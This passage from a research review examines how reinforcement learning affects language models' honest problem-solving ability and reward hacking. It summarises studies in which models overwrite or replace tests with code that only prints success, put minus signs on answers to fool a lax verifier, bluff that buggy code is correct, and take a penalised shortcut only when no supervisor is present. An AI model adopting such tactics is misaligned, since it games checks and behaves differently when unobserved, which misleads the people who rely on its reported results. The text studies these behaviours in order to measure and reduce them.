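Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On AIME 2024 questions that a ProRL model had stopped solving, perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12. Over 1,000 tokens, that increase makes a given text about $10^{96}$ times less likely. This figure applies to one exact wording, and the model may have many other ways to write a solution, so it does not establish that the solutions are lost entirely.

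In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks kept rising during training, while pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the Minerva benchmark, pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4% and pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Llama-3.2-3B was one exception, nearly doubling its pass@1 on Minerva and still gaining slightly on pass@256.

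They attribute the decline to *negative interference*, in which updates on some problems lower the probability of correct solutions to others. Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, can reason in words or by writing code. Words worked better on the training problems, so training moved the model towards words everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had been more accurate. The code solutions look more suppressed than lost, and a prompt asking for code might bring some of them back. A hack that works on every prompt could make honest attempts rare in the same way.

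Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely response fails. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with a forward KL penalty, which averages over the base model's responses instead of the trained policy's. On Minerva, SELF raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 to 71.7% without lowering pass@1 relative to GRPO.

The forward penalty does not weaken when a collapse makes a response rare, because it pushes each response's logit in proportion to the base model's probability minus the current one. In the running example, with one honest solution and one hack, it pushes the honest solution about 60 times as strongly as an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight. It also pulls the base model's failures and hacks back toward their base-model probabilities.

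### Evidence that training can enlarge it

In April 2026, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reported the opposite result for a model that uses a search tool. They measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each allows at most $T$ rounds of tool use. With $c_T$ successes in $n$ attempts at depth $T$, the estimate is

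$$\text{pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c_T}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The second limit matters for questions that need a chain of searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first identify the director. On 100 such "bridge" questions, with 64 attempts at each, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3 without searching, 67 with one search and 77 with up to five. If a test allowed too few search rounds, the model would fail questions it could otherwise solve, and we would wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

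After GRPO on 200 training questions, the model solved 81 of the 100, gaining five and losing one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do at any sampling budget, but these numbers are too small to support that. A split at least as uneven as five to one arises by chance about a fifth of the time, and a model that fails a question 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it. Their comparison with imitation is stronger. A model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions solved only 73. The GRPO model solved nine questions that this model missed, and missed one that it solved.

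They explain the result as training shifting probability among strategies the base model already used. On the five newly solved questions, the base model had found a plausible first page but failed to build the second search from it. Even the favourable result could therefore come from rare solutions becoming common.

Zhai and colleagues also tried an exploration bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of pages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. This bonus measures novelty against the current batch, whereas the frozen-reference bonus discussed earlier uses a fixed standard. The model trained with the batch bonus solved 78 bridge questions, with four gained and three lost. But a hardware conflict stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000, and the run without a bonus had reached only 78 by step 850, so this ablation is weak evidence about whether the bonus helps. The untrained model also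 averaged about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts, far more variety than a collapsed policy has, which left a novelty bonus little to add.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, June 2026) reported expansion in models at a much earlier stage of training. The researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. Some runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve. When the researchers first fine-tuned a checkpoint on written solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

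A budget of 32 attempts is small for this question, since 32 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 9%. Pass@32 also rises steeply even if solutions only become more frequent, going from one attempt in 100 to one in ten. The reward also covered formatting, so some of the gain may come from formatting answers in a way the checker could read.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. An early checkpoint spreads its probability widely, so training can strengthen many rare solutions. Once training has strengthened most of them, further updates mainly concentrate the policy. A collapsed policy is extremely concentrated, so the evidence of shrinkage seems more relevant to it.

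### Predicting gains from what a model can already do

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict what it will achieve. The two operations in the task were moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and adding three to the first digit. Each problem combined two to four operations, and only a fully correct sequence earned a reward. Qu trained small models on the separate operations, then gave some of them examples of combinations before applying GRPO.

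| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@64 before | Qwen3-1.7B: pass@1 after | Gemma-3-1B: pass@64 before | Gemma-3-1B: pass@1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 18.0% | 45.2% | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 89.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

Across three models, nine checkpoints started with a pass@64 of zero on the test problems, and eight stayed at zero. The exception was a Gemma checkpoint that, according to its logs, had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* prompts at least once in 64 attempts each before GRPO. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 samples, or about one in 21,000, which is rarer than honest solutions in the running example.

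This is the most encouraging number for a collapsed policy, because it suggests a few successes on a few prompts can be enough to start learning. But it comes from a toy task, and Gemma did not have to unlearn a well-practised hack. The result also means a developer should look for surviving solutions on the training prompts, where the learning signal will come from, as well as on held-out problems.

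Qwen3-1.7B could perform both operations almost perfectly but never combined them, and GRPO did not help. With 100 examples of combinations, 6% of its attempts succeeded, which was enough for GRPO to improve on. If a collapse leaves a model with the component skills, a modest amount of outside data might be enough to restore its ability to combine them.

### Honest ability in models that learned to hack

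Most of the runs above used sound rewards, so correct solutions competed with each other and with failures. A hack that works on every prompt competes with all honest solutions at once, so the 93% to 99% of questions that survived ordinary training probably overestimates how many would survive a collapse.

Some experiments measure honest ability after hacking. Khalifa and colleagues tracked the hidden reward as their models learned to hack. It levelled off in some models and fell in others, and they describe the fall as unlearning. But the loophole stayed open, so a model that could still do the arithmetic would have earned nothing extra by doing it.

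Wu and Tang tested this more directly by removing the loophole, but we can't tell from Phi-4-mini's low success rate on single attempts whether the other solutions had become ten or a million times rarer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems that included the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. The model learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Failure after replacement is weak evidence of inability, because a model that copies whatever number it finds will fail even on problems it could solve. Failure after removal is better evidence, but it does not show how many attempts the model would need to produce a correct answer.

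In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number. The models kept writing ordinary-looking reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the answer. If the reasoning were right, deleting the sign would make the solution honest, but training no longer rewarded right reasoning. One model answered −115,200 to a counting problem whose answer is 48, which is wrong even without the sign. Rescoring the hacks with the sign removed would take little extra work and would test how much of the models' ability to solve the problems survived.

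Wong and colleagues' model provides better evidence of suppression. In 14% of responses, it solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. It had solved about a fifth of its problems before training, so it seems to have kept a good part of its ability while tampering with the tests.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar coding environment in which the models' early hacks earned little reward because their code failed the tests they had rewritten. The models went back to attempting real solutions, solved few of the harder problems, and then found a kind of hack that worked. The policies could evidently still shift back to honest attempts, but this was before any hack had succeeded and therefore before a collapse. Since the models solved few of the harder problems even then, low honest ability after a collapse may have been present before it.

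### A measurement for a given model

For that reason the test has to start with a record of what the model could do before. Deng and colleagues provide a template. Before reinforcement learning, they drew 1,024 responses to each prompt in one of their coding environments and labelled every response as a hack, correct or other, which gives a separate success rate for each problem. A developer could do the same for a collapsed policy in three steps:

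1. Sample the base model and the collapsed policy on the same prompts, with a temperature of 1, no cutoff and the same limit on tool use.
2. Score each response with hidden tests that it cannot alter, and record correct solutions that also tamper with the visible tests.
3. On problems that only the base model solved, sample the collapsed policy again, first with an instruction not to tamper and then with honest openings of increasing length.

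Qu calls the success rates from different openings a *handoff curve*. They also offer a way around the cost of sampling. Drawing 30,000 responses to each of 100 problems takes 3 million responses, about 50 times as many as one of Deng and colleagues' training runs. But if the policy gives an opening $o$ the probability $\pi(o)$, and completes it honestly with probability $H(o)$, then

$$p \ge \pi(o)\,H(o)$$

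The model computes the probability of an honest opening directly, so this factor needs no sampling. Suppose an opening has a probability of 0.0002 and the policy completes it honestly in about half of 100 attempts. The overall honest success rate is then at least about 0.0001. This estimate takes 100 samples, while sampling full solutions from scratch would take tens of thousands. Adding the results for several openings tightens the bound, provided that no opening begins with another. A low total doesn't show that honest solutions are lost, since the policy may start them in some other way.

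The results would point to different sources of honest solutions:

| Where the collapsed policy succeeds | State of the ability | Where to get honest solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under the ordinary prompt | Rare | The policy's own samples |
| Only with the instruction not to tamper | Suppressed | The same policy with that instruction |
| Only after an honest opening | Able to finish solutions, but not to start them | Completions of borrowed openings |
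| Nowhere, within the budget | Lost for practical purposes | An earlier checkpoint, another model or written solutions |

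## Does wider exploration find honest solutions or more hacks?

A wider search can help a collapsed policy find honest solutions it rarely produces, but it also turns up hacks that the policy has not used before. Suppose each response has a probability $u$ of being an honest solution and $v$ of being a new kind of hack. The policy then finds an honest solution before a new hack with probability $u/(u+v)$, so a search that doubles both $u$ and $v$ leaves this probability unchanged. Even if the policy finds the honest solution first, training keeps it only if the reward favours it.

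### Small games with two rewards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained language models on text versions of games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each game has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The model moves one square at a time and loses a point for each move. Its prompt includes the grid and the four possible moves but not the goal or the rewards.

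Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with four episodes per group and up to 50 moves per episode. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum on both rewards.

In Boat Race, the model is meant to sail clockwise around a small track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. Models of every size instead learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. For the two larger models, observed reward levelled off at about +22 while hidden reward ended near 0. Sailing laps would have earned a hidden reward near +50.

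In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes. The model can see whether the supervisor is there. Two of three runs at 7 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about +25 and a hidden reward of about +10. At 14 billion, the figures were about +40 and +25, although the budget ran out before those runs converged.

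Çağatan and Zhao attribute both results to too little exploration. In their account, the models were competent enough to find the nearest source of reward but settled on it before trying anything better. The rules of the two games suggest a different explanation.

### What the observed reward favours

The table gives each behaviour's score over an episode. The Boat Race scores follow from the rules. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the shortcut's scores of 47 and 17. The scores for the long route use Çağatan and Zhao's rough estimate of the maximum.

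| Game | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one tile | 25 | 0 |
| Boat Race | Sailing laps | 25 | 50 |
| Absent Supervisor, unsupervised | Shortcut | 47 | 17 |
| Absent Supervisor, unsupervised | Long route | about 40 | about 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, supervised | Shortcut | 17 | 17 |
| Absent Supervisor, supervised | Long route | about 40 | about 40 |

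Çağatan and Zhao call sailing laps the globally optimal policy in Boat Race and report that their models never sampled it. It is optimal only for the hidden reward, because laps and the two-square loop earn the same observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that sailed laps without training on the game, earned an observed reward of 24.07, barely above the loop's 22. A GRPO group with two perfect loops and two perfect sets of laps would give all four an advantage of zero. Boat Race therefore resembles an open loophole, where training favours whichever accepted behaviour is already more common, as in the digit task of Moya and colleagues.

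An older experiment supports this reading. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a reinforcement learning agent whose moves were random at first and became gradually less so over 900,000 steps. A random agent finishes about one in seven 100-move episodes at least one clockwise lap ahead, so Rainbow must have gone round the track many times, yet it still learned to move back and forth. Changing the reward did prevent this. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten agents trained on the true return in the same game, all of which behaved well, whereas an agent trained on the observed reward finds the exploit by itself.

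Exploration could not have removed the hack in Absent Supervisor, because the shortcut earns about 7 points more than the long route when no supervisor is present. The policy with the highest observed reward takes the shortcut only in unsupervised episodes, and averages about 43 observed reward and 28 hidden reward. The largest model's results are close to those averages. Its observed average of 40 is possible only if it avoided the penalty tile in more than half of the supervised episodes, so it must have found the long route. Training seems to have reinforced whichever route earned more observed reward in each type of episode.

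Island Navigation tests exploration more fairly because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The model should reach a goal and avoid the water, which ends the episode if touched. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, but most models learned to walk into the water because failing early takes fewer moves than failing late. One 14-billion-parameter run found the goal and scored close to the maximum. The reward strongly favoured the better policy, and most runs failed because they did not find that policy.

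### Four remedies that changed little

Çağatan and Zhao tried four ways of fixing the failures:

| Remedy | Games with reported results | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit for single moves | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | Same failures |
| A prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
| A history of 10 moves instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | Same shortcut |
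| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.01 | All four training games | No change in the failures |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.1 | All four training games | Incoherent output and very low reward |

The first remedy used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares different moves made from the same position. The exploration prompt included instructions to consider unvisited parts of the grid and question whether the obvious move was best. The longer history was meant to help the model detect when it was repeating itself.

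The only reported results for the prompt and the history come from a game whose observed reward favours the hack in half of its episodes, so their failure there is weak evidence about whether they help a policy find honest solutions that the reward would favour. The Island Navigation results are better evidence against step-level credit and the entropy bonus.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for being uncertain about its next token. In principle, this should have helped in Boat Race. A policy that moved on from each arrow tile half the time would be less predictable than the loop, yet still earn 25 observed points and a hidden reward of about 25. But the model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the move takes only a few tokens. An even choice between two moves adds at most 0.69 to the entropy of the whole response. If the bonus is averaged over 200 tokens and has a coefficient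 of 0.01, that choice adds only about 0.00003 points. The model earns most of the bonus by varying its wording, which may be why a larger coefficient ruined the text before it changed the route. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that the games need sustained commitment to another route rather than local variation in tokens.

Telling a model what the task is had a larger effect. Without any training, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9 in Boat Race, and instructing it to complete laps raised this to 22. A developer who knows what an honest solution looks like can therefore direct the search towards it, which a general request to explore does not do.

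### Hacking that returns after failed attempts

Boat Race offers its hack from the first move. A coding model has to write a hack that works, and its first attempts may fail. As the previous section described, the models in *From Rebound to Remedy* gave up hacking for a time and then returned to it. Wu and Tang found the same three phases in all five runs of Phi-4-mini and of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Steps | What the policy mostly did | Why it changed |
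| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | Rewrote the tests, but kept checks that its own code failed | These hacks earned little |
| 10–25 | Tried to solve the problems | It solved few of the medium and hard ones |
| 25 onwards | Replaced the tests with code that only printed a success message | These hacks earned full reward |

Working hacks began to take over after about 25 steps, or 6,400 responses at 256 per step. The policy kept whichever approach first earned a steady reward.

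Wu and Tang varied how much reward honest solutions could earn. When they used easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to hacking. In a second test, they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made both models hack sooner. This is good causal evidence because the limit changed neither the problems nor the loophole.

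Hacking may fall early in a run only because the policy has not yet found a hack that works. If honest solutions remain scarce, further search of any kind gives the policy more chances to find a working hack.

Making hacks less rewarding reduced hacking and produced more honest solutions without wider exploration. Wu and Tang lowered the reward of responses whose internal activations resembled those for sentences about taking shortcuts. With the same number of samples, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of LeetCode problems it solved without access to the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

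### How hard the hack is to find

Other models take much longer to find hacks. The Qwen models that EleutherAI trained learned to hack only slowly unless asked to look for hacks. This held across many reinforcement learning setups, mainly using models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, even though the coding problems contained hints about their loopholes. The researchers measured hacking as the difference between the reward from a weak verifier and the reward from a secure one. In the run they present, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of the growth came from buggy but honest programs that passed weak tests.

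The slow learning seems to reflect what a model tends to try more than what it can do. After fine-tuning on 13 types of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of exploits from 13 other types when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. An exploration prompt could therefore be risky if it leads a coding model to examine the verifier, though no one has tested this directly.

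Whether a model collapses into hacking also depends on the mix of training problems. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents that describe exploits. Before reinforcement learning, when prompted to hack, it solved 7.9% of problems honestly and exploited 2.1%. GRPO then led to almost total exploitation within tens of steps on training sets rich in the three kinds of exploit the model already used most, but not on sets where those exploits were scarce. A model that solves more problems honestly than it hacks overall can therefore still collapse on a training set with enough easy loopholes.

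In follow-up work, EleutherAI tracked when GPT-OSS-20B began to use different exploits during fine-tuning. Four types appeared only at a later checkpoint, and these were generally more complicated than the early ones. The earliest hacks looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 successful hacks contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later one. The model was trained on exploits with supervised learning, so the timing may differ in reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that a model can find simple hacks by accident while trying to solve the problem, and that an instruction not to cheat would do little to prevent this.

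In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the task and of the hack separately. They gave existing models, without further training, word games and puzzles along with a file system with planted loopholes. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily as the games got harder, for example when a word game allowed two guesses instead of six.

The models hacked less often when the hack was harder to find. When the prompt gave the location of a file with the answer, two of the five models hacked every time. When they had to find the file themselves, they never hacked, even if it was in their own home directory. The other three hacked less as the researchers buried the file deeper and finally encrypted it. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

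Three models also played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Longer exploration made these models more likely to hack, although they remembered the hack from earlier games and did not learn it through weight updates.

### When honest attempts pay more

An honest *attempt* can earn less than a hack because it may fail, as in the earlier calculation for an imperfect monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) isolates this effect in tasks where the model knows both options from the start, so it does not have to discover the hack.

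In one task, the model judges whether a Python function has a bug. The answer "correct" earns $b$ without any check. The answer "buggy" earns $r$ if the model also gives an input that exposes a bug. When the function does have a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always pays, while an honest attempt pays with probability $p$. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

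Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before reinforcement learning and tested this rule in seven conditions that used logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 did collapse, but some just below 1 recovered. In four runs on logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to 6–48%, then climbed back to 68–85%.

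The recoveries happened because practice made the honest attempts better. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's starting success rate. The expected reward was the same at first, but the model could no longer raise it by improving. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the runs with a real check stayed honest or recovered, and two ended in between.

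The same comparison helps explain the rebound on LeetCode. At the 15.2% success rate that Phi-4-mini reached without the loophole, an honest attempt earns about 0.96 points on average if the code compiles, while a working hack earns 3.5. More exploration would not change that ranking unless it also made honest attempts succeed much more often. Easier problems can change the ranking, and so can a larger reward for honest solutions if the verifier can recognise them.

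Raising the honest reward too far can push models to report bugs in correct programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the ratio to 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies starts from a collapsed policy and compares different ways of searching for honest solutions. Çağatan and Zhao began with models that could barely play the games. Wu and Tang tracked models as they collapsed but did not study recovery. The experiments on exploration bonuses, borrowed samples and importance weights used policies that had not collapsed.

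The missing experiment would train copies of one collapsed policy in four ways: with plain GRPO, with an exploration bonus, with another policy's responses mixed in, and with the same mixture under importance weights. Every version would need the same sampling budget, counting the other policy's responses and any that a filter discards. Otherwise, a method could look efficient because its extra samples weren't counted. Running each version with the loophole open and again with it closed would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the reward.

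Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini would be a suitable starting point because it kept much of its general programming ability after its collapse. It still solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, compared with 68.2% when trained without the loophole. By running hidden tests on every accepted response, researchers could count new hacks and new honest solutions separately and record which came first on each problem.

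Such a comparison would need repeated runs. A run as long as Wu and Tang's draws 51,200 responses. If plain GRPO produced one honest solution per 10,000 responses throughout the run, it would find about five, and a method with twice that rate would find about ten. Chance could easily produce that difference between two single runs. With five runs of each method, the expected totals would be about 26 and 51, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain.
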